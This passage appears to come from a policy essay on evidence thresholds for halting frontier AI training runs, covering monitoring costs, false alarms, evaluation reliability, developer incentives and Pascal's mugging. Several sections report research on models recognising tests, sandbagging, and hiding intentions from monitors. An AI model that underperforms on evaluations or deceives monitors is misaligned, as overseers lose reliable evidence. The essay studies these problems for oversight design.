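Restart costs make brief pauses less attractive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to check each paused workload individually before resuming it, and some needed changes first. If stopping and restarting a run costs $1 billion, the minimum probability for a pause in the two-stage example rises from 11% to about 14%. The renewal threshold stays the same because the developer must pay to restart eventually, although it pays twice if it restarts too early and has to stop again.

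Repeated stops are plausible. The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company said it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If each stop has a high fixed cost, one pause long enough to complete the tests is better than several that end without an answer.

The first pause should therefore last as long as the decisive test takes. A two-week pause would have been 11 days too short for Astra. For a biological capability, a two-week pause would mostly be wasted unless inspectors had a test that was quicker than a full trial and informative enough to justify renewing the pause.

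A fixed deadline also gives the developer a reason to delay. If the pause ends automatically after two weeks, a developer that takes ten days to provide access leaves inspectors only four days for testing. The agreement could prevent this by starting the two weeks when inspectors receive full access. Alternatively, the run could stay stopped until the developer documents its safety, which is closer to what OpenAI recommended for frontier reinforcement learning. That rule removes the incentive to delay, but it could turn a pause ordered on an 11% probability into an indefinite halt.

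Rising monitoring costs also limit how long an international pause is worth renewing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two leading countries whose computing power keeps growing while they wait. If the country that is behind secretly resumes development, it needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six months after two years. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so deterring a breach requires more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start.

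The dates depend on assumed values, but the mechanism is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. Governments could have excellent evidence for another renewal and still not be able to trust each other to comply with it. In the same example, joint safety research, which both sides can verify, extends the limit to about 25 months.

### Measures short of a halt

Inspectors may have options between halting a run and leaving it alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists isolated test environments, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. The halt formula applies to each of these measures, using the measure's cost and the share of the risk it removes.

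OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Its system also uses sequential testing: inexpensive detectors check every word or word fragment the model produces, and only suspicious cases go to more expensive automated investigators.

If monitoring covered half of Anthropic's computing at that rate, it would cost about $2 billion over six months. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that it removes 40% of the risk. With q × D at $100 billion, monitoring prevents $40 billion of expected damage from a dangerous model, so its threshold is 5%.

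Once monitoring is in place, a halt prevents less additional harm. It can remove half of the remaining $60 billion, so its threshold rises from 3/50 (6%) to 3/30 (10%). Inspectors should do nothing below 5%, require monitoring between 5% and 10%, and add a two-week halt above 10%. A drafter who compares a halt only with doing nothing will therefore set the threshold too low whenever a cheaper measure would prevent some of the same harm.

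Monitoring reduces some risks more than others. It can catch a model that attacks outside systems during training, but it does little about thieves who copy the model and run it elsewhere. It can also miss a model that hides its intentions. Forlini notes that a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, doesn't always reflect its actual goals. If the dangerous capability is skill at deceiving monitors, the 40% reduction could fall to almost nothing, and the threshold for a halt would return to about 6%.

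Slowing a developer down can increase the total risk. In a version of Gan's model where the rival keeps racing, limiting the leader's monthly risk makes the leader safer but raises the risk to the world, because the rival catches up when both countries' models are already very capable. Making the leader use older models for its research has the same effect. In that scenario e is negative for the world, so no amount of evidence about the leader's model would justify either measure on its own.

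## What else changes when the threshold is lowered?

In the last section's main example, a halt cost $3 billion and prevented $50 billion of expected damage, which gave a threshold of 6%. When inspectors apply a threshold that low to a whole industry, most of the models they stop may be harmless. Developers and governments will also adapt to the rule, and some of their responses could leave inspectors with worse evidence.

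### Counting the false alarms

Suppose developers start 200 large training runs, and 4 of them produce a model with the dangerous capability, a base rate of 2%. Inspectors use the best test from the last section, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. On average it flags 3.6 dangerous models and 19.6 harmless ones, or about 23 in total. About 16% of the flagged models are dangerous, which is well above the 6% threshold. Inspectors should therefore halt all 23 runs, even though about five in six halts will be needless.

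The 23 halts cost about $70 billion and prevent $180 billion of expected damage, though many people would call this a bad record. If inspectors stop a hundred runs that each have a 6% chance of being dangerous, about 94 of those models will be harmless. As DeKay showed for criminal courts, applying a threshold correctly doesn't guarantee an attractive ratio of errors.

The test still misses one dangerous model in ten, so inspectors might want to loosen it. Suppose that accepting weaker signs of danger would let them catch 99% of dangerous models but make them wrongly flag 40% of harmless ones. They would flag about 82 models, 59 more than before. Only 0.6% of the additional models would be dangerous, far below the threshold. Halting them would cost $177 billion and prevent $18 billion of expected damage.

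| Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Share of added models that are dangerous | Net benefit of halting all flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 16% | – | $110 billion |
| 95% | 20% | 9% | 1% | $61 billion |
| 99% | 40% | 5% | 0.6% | −$49 billion |

In the middle row, the flagged models have an average 9% chance of being dangerous, so the group is above the 6% threshold. But the 20 models that the looser test added each have only a 1% chance, so inspectors should let those runs continue. They have to apply the threshold to each level of evidence separately, because an average can hide weak cases among strong ones.

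Likelihood ratios give the same answer. With a base rate of 2%, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 49 before any test. To raise the probability to 6%, or odds of 6 to 94, the evidence must be about 3 times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. A flag from the original test has a ratio of 9. The weaker signs that the loosest test adds occur in 9% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, a ratio of 0.3, so they are evidence that a model is harmless.

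| Proof threshold | Ratio needed if 0.5% of runs are dangerous | If 2% are dangerous | If 20% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12.7 | 3.1 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 199 | 49 | 4 |
| 90% | 1,791 | 441 | 36 |

If only one run in 200 is dangerous, a flag from the original test is too weak to justify a halt even at the 6% threshold. If one in five is dangerous, inspectors should halt a run unless they have fairly good evidence that it is safe. Most tests could not meet the standard in the bottom row. At a 2% base rate, a test that caught 90% of dangerous models would meet it only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless model in 490.

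### How reliable capability evaluations are

These calculations assume that inspectors know the test's error rates. Nobody knows them for real capability evaluations, because measuring them would take a large set of models whose true capabilities were already known. Misses seem to be the bigger problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability" and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current assessments of AI models' abilities and tendencies unreliable.

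One cause is under-elicitation, the poor prompting and missing tools that the Carnegie primer warned about. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, describes how models that fail a task without tools or extra software often succeed once testers provide them. The evaluation group Apollo Research calls this the "evals gap". A test result therefore reflects both the model and how testers used it. Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by giving models tools, testing versions that do not refuse harmful requests, and making small changes to a model's parameters.

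Evaluators may also have no good test for the most serious capabilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this by assuming that the detection rate falls to 10% above a certain level of danger. In the model, evaluators have about a 10% or 40% chance of never noticing that an AI system has crossed the danger threshold, depending on the other detection rates. These figures come from assumptions, but the pattern is plausible for halt triggers. A biological weapon is much harder to test for than a cyberattack, so the miss rate could be highest where a miss does the most damage.

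Another problem is that models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of conversations and coding sessions from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model rates the test record as more likely to be a test about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

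Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured how well models can spot tests, not how often models consider the question unprompted. They also found that about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real-use records depended on which model produced them. Every model they asked rated text from one Claude model as the most like real use. Some of the models' apparent skill at spotting tests may therefore come from recognising a writing style, although Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

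*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is more encouraging. The institute built simulated coding tasks, and every model it asked did little better than chance at telling them from its staff's real use of Claude Code, a programming tool. But two Claude models could pick out its tests for sabotage when asked. Evaluators can evidently make simulated routine work look real, but a halt trigger depends on tests of dangerous abilities, which are harder to make look ordinary.

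Recognising a test does harm only if it changes the model's behaviour, and findings conflict on whether it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one experiment in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Evaluators already treat the problem as serious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

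Much of this research concerns how models tend to behave. Tests of what they can do go wrong in this way mainly when a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform in tests. After 160 hours of work, another team had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging.

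The evaluators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models themselves, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on correct examples of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, and Taylor and colleagues note that a model that learned to sandbag on its own might be easier or harder to catch. Still, inspectors should not assume that looking harder for deception will reduce misses without adding false alarms.

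### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 40% of dangerous models always pass the test, because they hide the capability or testers fail to bring it out, and the test works normally on the rest. The test would then flag 54% of dangerous models instead of 90%, and would still flag 10% of harmless ones.

| | Test works normally | 40% of dangerous models always pass |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 9 | 5.4 |
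| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| A 20% probability falls, after a clean result, to | 3% | 11% |

A flag is still fairly strong evidence, but a clean result is worth about as little as a low score from the badly prompted test described earlier, and the model would remain above the 6% threshold. The difference arises because a model that can do something may fail to do it for many reasons, while a model that cannot do it will seldom succeed by accident. (Memorised answers are an exception.)

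Lowering the threshold would not solve this. The weakened test would pass about 178 of the 200 runs, and about 1% of those would be dangerous. Inspectors could not tell which ones, because a threshold can only separate models that produce different evidence. To stop the dangerous runs, they would have to halt all 178, which would cost $535 billion and prevent $92 billion of expected damage.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme version of the problem. A black-box test examines only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model is dangerous only when its input contains a feature that is common in real use but appears in one test question in 10,000. A test of 500 questions would miss the feature more than 95% of the time, so a clean result would reduce a 20% probability of danger only to about 19%.

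Asking more questions of the same kind would help very slowly, so inspectors would do better to examine the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity, and it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Inspectors could do this only if the developer gave them access to the model's parameters.

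An agreement could also require inspectors to report more than "passed". *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that produces a limited claim instead of a score. For a halt trigger, inspectors might report which tasks the model failed, which tools it had, and whether it showed signs of recognising the test. Whoever decides on the halt could then judge how much the result should lower the probability.

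### Detection rates in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors do set target error rates in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. For its checks on nuclear accounts, the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* gives detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). The agency usually sets the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies inspectors have to investigate.

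These rates would have the following effects on a 2% probability of wrongdoing:

| Check | Detection | False alarms | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accounts, high level | 90% | 5% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear accounts, low level | 20% | 5% | 8% | 1.7% |
| The AI test in the example | 90% | 10% | 16% | 0.2% |

A single clean result from a low-level check means little. Ten independent checks at that level would catch a diversion 89% of the time, but would also have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

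The agency can choose its detection rate because it is counting physical objects. The 2022 edition of the glossary, also from the IAEA, gives a formula for how many containers to measure:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, β is the accepted probability of missing a diversion, and D is the number of containers a country would have to empty to get a "significant quantity" of material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a store has 200 containers holding 2 kilograms of plutonium each, D is 4. Inspectors must then measure 88 containers for a 90% chance of detection, but only 11 for a 20% chance.

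The IAEA's glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". OpenAI used almost the same words about Astra, but the IAEA also specifies the amount in kilograms. AI evaluators cannot calculate a sample size the way nuclear inspectors can, because a model may deliberately underperform on every question, however long the test is. An empty container weighs the same whether or not anyone is checking it.

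Even in nuclear safeguards, the detection targets are aspirational. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) recounts that an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Limited resources and resistance from member countries have kept inspections too infrequent to meet the agency's goals. Cochran also found it puzzling that the agency aimed to detect a diversion of plutonium metal within a month, even though it estimated that a country could turn the metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. A halt agreement that sets a 90% detection target could miss it in similar ways.

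A nuclear alarm also leads first to an investigation rather than a plant closure. This reduces the harm from false alarms, and inspectors of AI models could do the same where a run can safely continue for a few more days. If they gave the 23 flagged models a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 5 models would fail again, and about 62% of those would be dangerous. A model that failed one test and passed the other would again have a 2% chance of being dangerous, and its run could continue.

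### Deterring harm and discouraging useful work

The example so far assumes that developers start the same 200 runs whatever the rule. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow criticises traditional standards of proof mainly for taking behaviour as given in this way. He argues that the standard should depend on how people act in anticipation of a judgment. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, because people expect courts to punish them more often. But it also discourages useful acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. For example, a doctor who fears a mistaken malpractice judgment may turn away high-risk patients.

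The best standard balances the two effects. In Kaplow's version, courts should punish when:

likelihood ratio > (Chilled × Loss) / (Deterred × Gain)

Chilled is the number of useful acts people give up when the expected punishment rises, and Deterred is the number of harmful acts they give up. Loss is the value of a useful act, and Gain is the net benefit of preventing a harmful one. Suppose the same increase in expected punishment discourages three useful acts for every harmful one, and preventing a harmful act is worth twice as much as a useful act. The evidence must then have a likelihood ratio above 1.5. The formula does not include the share of defendants who are guilty, although that share is central to the traditional standards.

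Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct separately, because refusing a licence directly determines what happens next. For these decisions he uses the error-cost comparison behind the 6% threshold, so the share of harmful cases matters again. The inspectors in the 200-run example apply this rule, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 3 in that case.

A halt trigger belongs under both headings, because it stops a run and also affects which runs developers begin. Kaplow compares such mixed cases to drug approval, which keeps harmful drugs off the market but also influences how much research companies do. The total benefit is the sum of the two kinds of benefit, and the total cost is the sum of the two kinds of cost. If developers' reactions doubled the total cost of flagging harmless models and changed nothing else, the required likelihood ratio would rise to about 6, equivalent to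 a threshold of 11%. If their reactions instead doubled the benefit of flagging dangerous models, the threshold would fall to about 3%.

Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. Developers often can't foresee that a run will produce a dangerous capability, which weakens deterrence. But they do have some control, and a company that feared a halt might exclude weapon-making material from its training data, or secure its systems before the run instead of during it.

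These reactions can produce odd results. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) shows that raising the standard can increase the number of innocent people punished, because more of them then take part in the activity. Suppose there are 100 harmless runs under a lower standard and inspectors halt 10% of them, which makes 10 needless halts. If a higher standard attracts 300 harmless runs and inspectors halt 5%, there are 15. The base rate changes as well, so a threshold based on last year's figures may make those figures wrong once it takes effect.

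False alarms can weaken deterrence too. In *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011) explain that people have a reason to obey the law only to the extent that obeying makes punishment less likely. Punishing the innocent weakens that reason just as much as letting the guilty go. With the original AI test, a developer that makes its model harmless cuts the chance of a halt from 90% to 10%, which saves it an expected $2.4 billion. With the loosest test, the chance falls from 99% to 40%, an expected saving of only $1.8 billion. The loosest test catches more dangerous models but gives developers less reason to avoid building them.

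Rizzolli and Saraceno conclude that when punishment is costly, the best standard is higher than the one that deters the most crime. Kaplow considers the effect of costly punishment ambiguous, because a higher standard also leads more people to commit harmful acts, which leaves more people to punish. For halts, the disagreement matters only if developers respond strongly to the rule.

### How developers might respond

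Developers can most easily avoid a trigger finding by having no evidence. If testing is voluntary, an untested model's run continues, because its 2% chance of being dangerous is below the threshold. Testing a harmless model carries a 10% chance of a $3 billion halt, or an expected cost of $0.3 billion. For a dangerous model, the expected cost is $2.7 billion. All developers therefore have a reason to avoid the test, especially those with dangerous models.

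With a threshold of 50%, this problem would not arise in the example. A flagged model has only a 16% chance of being dangerous, so a flag alone could never stop a run, and developers would risk almost nothing by testing. Lowering the threshold makes the test useful to inspectors but also gives developers a reason to avoid it. It can discourage disclosure in the same way. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra when it alone controlled the consequences. If that announcement had automatically stopped all work on the model, the company might have worded it more cautiously, or put off the evaluation that led to it.

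A low threshold therefore needs mandatory testing and a rule for developers that refuse it. Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent. The IAEA's examples of a possible anomaly include denying or restricting inspectors' access, as well as missing material. Lawyers call it an adverse inference when a decision-maker counts a refusal as evidence against the party that refuses.

How much a refusal should count as evidence of danger depends on how much more often developers with dangerous models refuse than developers with harmless ones. If 60% of developers with dangerous models refuse a test and 10% of those with harmless models do, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 6. It raises a 2% probability that the model is dangerous to 11%, which is enough for a halt. If 30% of developers with harmless models refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 4%.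 Inspectors can strengthen the inference by removing innocent reasons for refusing, for example by testing the model on the developer's own premises. Once developers know that refusing will certainly lead to a halt, most of those with harmless models should prefer a test that they have a 90% chance of passing.

Mandatory tests can still be poor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They want auditors to choose their own criteria, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Under their proposal, an audit finding would lapse once its main assumptions no longer held, because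 models change constantly.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a treaty could not currently rely on auditors to detect a determined cheat.

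Concealing evidence must also cost a developer more than disclosing it. Suppose a developer finds signs of a dangerous capability and expects a $3 billion halt if it reports them. If inspectors have a 90% chance of discovering the concealment and would then order the same halt, a fine of just over $0.3 billion removes the incentive to hide them. If inspectors have only a 20% chance, the fine must exceed $12 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million for violating a safety framework would make almost no difference.

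Fines on that scale would frighten honest developers too, unless the standard of proof for imposing them was high. In Kaplow's formal model, heavier penalties with stronger proof can deter just as much as lighter penalties with weaker proof, without discouraging as much useful activity. An agreement could set a 6% probability of danger as the threshold for halting a run, but require clear evidence that a developer hid something before fining it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, which legally protect auditors and researchers who investigate in good faith and follow established practices.

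Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would avoid most of these difficulties by basing a pause on the amount of computation. They reject capability evaluations as the main trigger because these cannot address unknown dangers. Under a computation limit, a developer gains nothing from sandbagging or weak testing. But a limit that stopped all 200 runs in the example would cost $600 billion and prevent $200 billion of expected damage. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a computation limit would also become outdated as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. They would use broad capability tests to adjust the limit, with a large safety margin while the tests remain imprecise.

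The amount of computation a training run uses may work better as a trigger for testing than for halting. Any run above a certain amount would have to undergo an independent evaluation, and inspectors would need evidence from that evaluation before stopping the run. Developers could still try to stay just below that amount, but they could no longer avoid a halt by choosing not to test for danger.

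A developer could also move to a country outside the agreement. This reduces the benefit of halting the remaining runs, because a rival elsewhere may create the same danger. If the share of the risk that a halt removes falls from 50% to 15%, the threshold rises from 6% to 20%, and a flagged model with a 16% chance of being dangerous would then fall below it. A threshold that is right while every major developer takes part can be too low once some have left.

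### How governments might respond

A 6% threshold would make it easier for an inspector to delay a rival country on purpose. Suppose the rival's model is harmless and the inspector runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. There is a 64% chance that at least one test will produce an alarm. If the inspector reports only that result, it may look strong enough to justify a halt.

Kaplow raises a similar concern about governments that prosecute their political opponents. A government can concentrate its resources on a few targets and perhaps fabricate evidence, so a very high standard of proof may be best in such cases. But these cases are hard to identify, because prosecutions of corrupt officials can look much the same from outside. Applying the high standard to everyone would also protect those officials.

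The same difficulty arises with halts. Raising the threshold to 50% would make it harder for a rival's inspectors to abuse the process, but in the 200-run example it would also prevent every halt based on a single flag, including the 3.6 justified ones. Procedural protections would block fewer justified halts. The governments could agree on the tests in advance, require inspectors to publish every result, and have evaluators from both countries run the tests together. It might also help to require a country that orders a halt to pause its own comparable runs until the dispute ends. That would discourage frivolous findings by a country with as much to lose as its rival, but not by one that was far behind and had few such runs to pause.

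A government that considers the findings unfair or too expensive may leave the agreement. If a country hosted half of the 200 runs, halts would cost it about $35 billion under the original test and $124 billion under the loosest one, while every other country would share the benefit of reduced risk. That country could be worse off even if the total benefit exceeded the total cost.

Member countries could reduce that pressure with a common fund that compensates developers for needless halts. A developer would recover the $3 billion if later tests cleared its model, and nothing if they showed it was dangerous. Across the 200 runs, the fund would pay out about $59 billion, although transfers between members are not an additional loss to them as a group. Developers with harmless models would then have little reason to avoid testing, and the expected saving from building a harmless model would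 rise from $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion. The scheme would depend on the accuracy of the later tests, because the fund would sometimes pay the developer of a dangerous model that passed them.

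## When should error costs not settle the standard?

The 6% threshold in the main example is based on a disaster that would cause $10 trillion in damage. If the damage were 1,000 times greater and nothing else changed, the threshold would be 0.006%. As the damage grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, and any suspicion would justify a halt.

Loss estimates can easily become very large. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, which puts the threshold at about 1 in 133,000. Counting a trillion people who might otherwise be born lowers it to about 1 in 17 million.

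Part of this fall in the threshold comes from mistakenly keeping the chance that a missed capability leads to disaster at 1% even as the losses grow. A capability with a 1% chance of causing another Covid may be far less likely to kill everyone. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the threshold for a loss of $80 quadrillion is 7.5%, close to where it started. Cases are harder when the potential loss grows faster than its probability shrinks.

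### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with the story of a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He offers to use magic to give Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for Pascal's wallet. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is 1 in 10 quadrillion. But the expected gain is 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

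The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier, in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He pointed out that a few symbols can describe a number too large to write out, such as a tower of more than 7 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A claim about that many lives is hardly more complicated than a claim about a thousand. If simpler claims are more probable, the claim's probability need not fall in proportion to the number of lives.

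A halt agreement could fail in the same way. Anyone could write to the inspectors that a particular run will destroy a vast future civilisation. If the inspectors gave this any probability above zero, a large enough claimed population would oblige them to stop the run.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a chance of something good, however tiny, is better than a certain, modest benefit if the good is large enough. Most philosophers find this absurd, but *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

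Rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Anyone who wants to avoid that result must either refuse an exchange that looks excellent or accept that every ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

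The paradox also applies to harms. An agency that refuses to be fanatical must treat some disaster as so bad that a far worse one hardly counts for more. It might then see no reason to prefer a 10% chance of 4 billion deaths to a 9.99% chance of extinction.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result without a mugging scenario in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under his "dismal theorem", the amount people today should give up for each extra unit of future consumption can be unlimited.

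The theorem assumes that nobody knows how widely outcomes can vary, and that a limited amount of data cannot settle it. This gives the probability distribution a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. The theorem also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. In Weitzman's model, this value grows exponentially with the scale of the disaster while the probability falls more slowly than exponentially, so the product of the two keeps growing.

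Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version. Let c be consumption, and let the utility of c be c^(1−α) / (1−α), where a higher α means a stronger dislike of risk. Suppose that near zero the probability density of c is proportional to c^k, where a lower k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite only if:

α < k + 2

A fat tail produces the dismal result only when aversion to risk is also strong enough. The expected loss is finite when α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but infinite when α is 3.5 and k is 1.

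Nordhaus thinks that this aversion is unrealistic. Suppose people could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Weitzman's type of utility function implies that they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, which no society would do. Nordhaus also points out that an extreme outcome is irrelevant to a policy that cannot prevent it. The halt formula already accounts for this through e, the share of the risk that a halt removes.

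Other critics accept the theorem but doubt that it matters much. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that society should still spend only a finite amount on protection. The first unit set aside for the future may be infinitely valuable, but further units are not once people have saved enough to rule out destitution. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that this result assumes people can transfer wealth to the future with certainty. If the protection can fail, as a halt can, further units may again be infinitely valuable.

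Millner agrees with the criticism of the utility function and shows that a different function gives finite results. But replacing it raises the question of how bad a catastrophe is for a society. Even if every individual puts a limit on how bad an outcome can be, their combined preferences can have no limit, because a tiny number of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that his argument did not depend on the particular mathematics. Limiting the losses makes the result finite, but it is still very large and depends on where the limit is set.

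Nordhaus suggests a practical test, using the example of how far from an earthquake fault to build. Planners can repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer earthquakes and see whether the recommended distance stops changing much. The table applies this test to the $3 billion halt, starting with the $10 trillion disaster and adding others, each ten times worse than the last.

| Worst disaster included | Each is 100 times less likely than the last | Each is 10 times less likely | Each is 5 times less likely |
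|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| $100 trillion | 5.5% | 3% | 2% |
| $1 quadrillion | 5.4% | 2% | 0.9% |
| $10 quadrillion | 5.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

In the first column of results, the threshold settles at about 5.4% as worse cases are included, so inspectors can ignore the worst ones. In the other two columns it keeps falling, so the result depends on which cases inspectors leave out. Nobody has the data to tell which column describes AI.

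### Remedies for tiny probabilities

A limit on utility would stop the threshold from falling to zero, but as Weitzman warned, the choice of limit largely determines the answer. A limit of $100 trillion gives a threshold of 0.6% in the main example, and a limit of $80 quadrillion gives 1 in 133,000. The thesis *Tiny probabilities of vast value* also shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in people's lives, a limit on utility can favour options that are better for nobody and worse for some. Wilkinson adds that if each extra benefit counts for less as the world's total grows, today's decisions could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Other philosophers have attacked this argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

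Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This doesn't justify ignoring AI risk in general. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 1 in 10 existential risk from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, both above any sensible cut-off. But it also points out that a large risk consists of many small ones. The chance that a pandemic destroys civilisation in any given hour is tiny, so applying a cut-off to each hour separately could mean ignoring the whole risk.

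Training runs can be divided in the same way. Suppose inspectors ignore any risk below 1 in 10,000, and developers start 10,000 runs, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Inspectors would ignore every run, although the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests applying the cut-off to the total risk that a policy covers. A single drive is very unlikely to kill anyone, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is high enough to justify always wearing a seatbelt. For a halt agreement, the total is the risk from all the runs it governs.

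The third remedy is to require some evidence about the particular model before weighing error costs. The letter-writer's claim would then not justify a halt, because it could be made about any run. English courts similarly require a "real possibility" of harm, and the Parole Board disregards a bare allegation. The requirement has to be modest, though. If one run in five is dangerous, the earlier figures justify a halt unless there is fairly good evidence of safety, and requiring positive signs of danger would prevent that halt.

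Astronomical stakes therefore limit the use of low thresholds but do not rule them out. The drafters of an agreement can fix the size of the disaster they want to prevent, and refuse to let anyone enlarge it in a particular case, without a complete theory of tiny probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument about low probabilities and high stakes. A 6% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, combined with the 1% chance that the capability leads to disaster, gives a risk of about 1 in 1,700, which is far higher than the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion.

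### When halting could also bring disaster

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) argues instead that if one mugger might reward Pascal for paying, another might reward him for refusing. This reply resembles a well-known objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God, that some other god might punish believers. Similarly, someone who imagines an unlikely catastrophe from continuing a training run can usually imagine one from halting it, such as a careless rival taking the lead or the world lacking a technology it needs in a later emergency.

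This is also the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing". It forbids creating a risk, but both regulation and inaction create risks, so it forbids every option.

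Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, and they worry more about new dangers than familiar ones. People could easily make the first mistake when judging a halt, because nobody can name the patients whom a delayed medicine would have saved. Sunstein also notes that interested parties use the principle strategically. For example, European farmers invoke it against American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

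The halt formula can include a danger on the other side. Let h be the chance that halting itself causes a disaster of the same size, whether or not the model is dangerous. The threshold becomes:

p* = (C + h × D) / (q × e × D)

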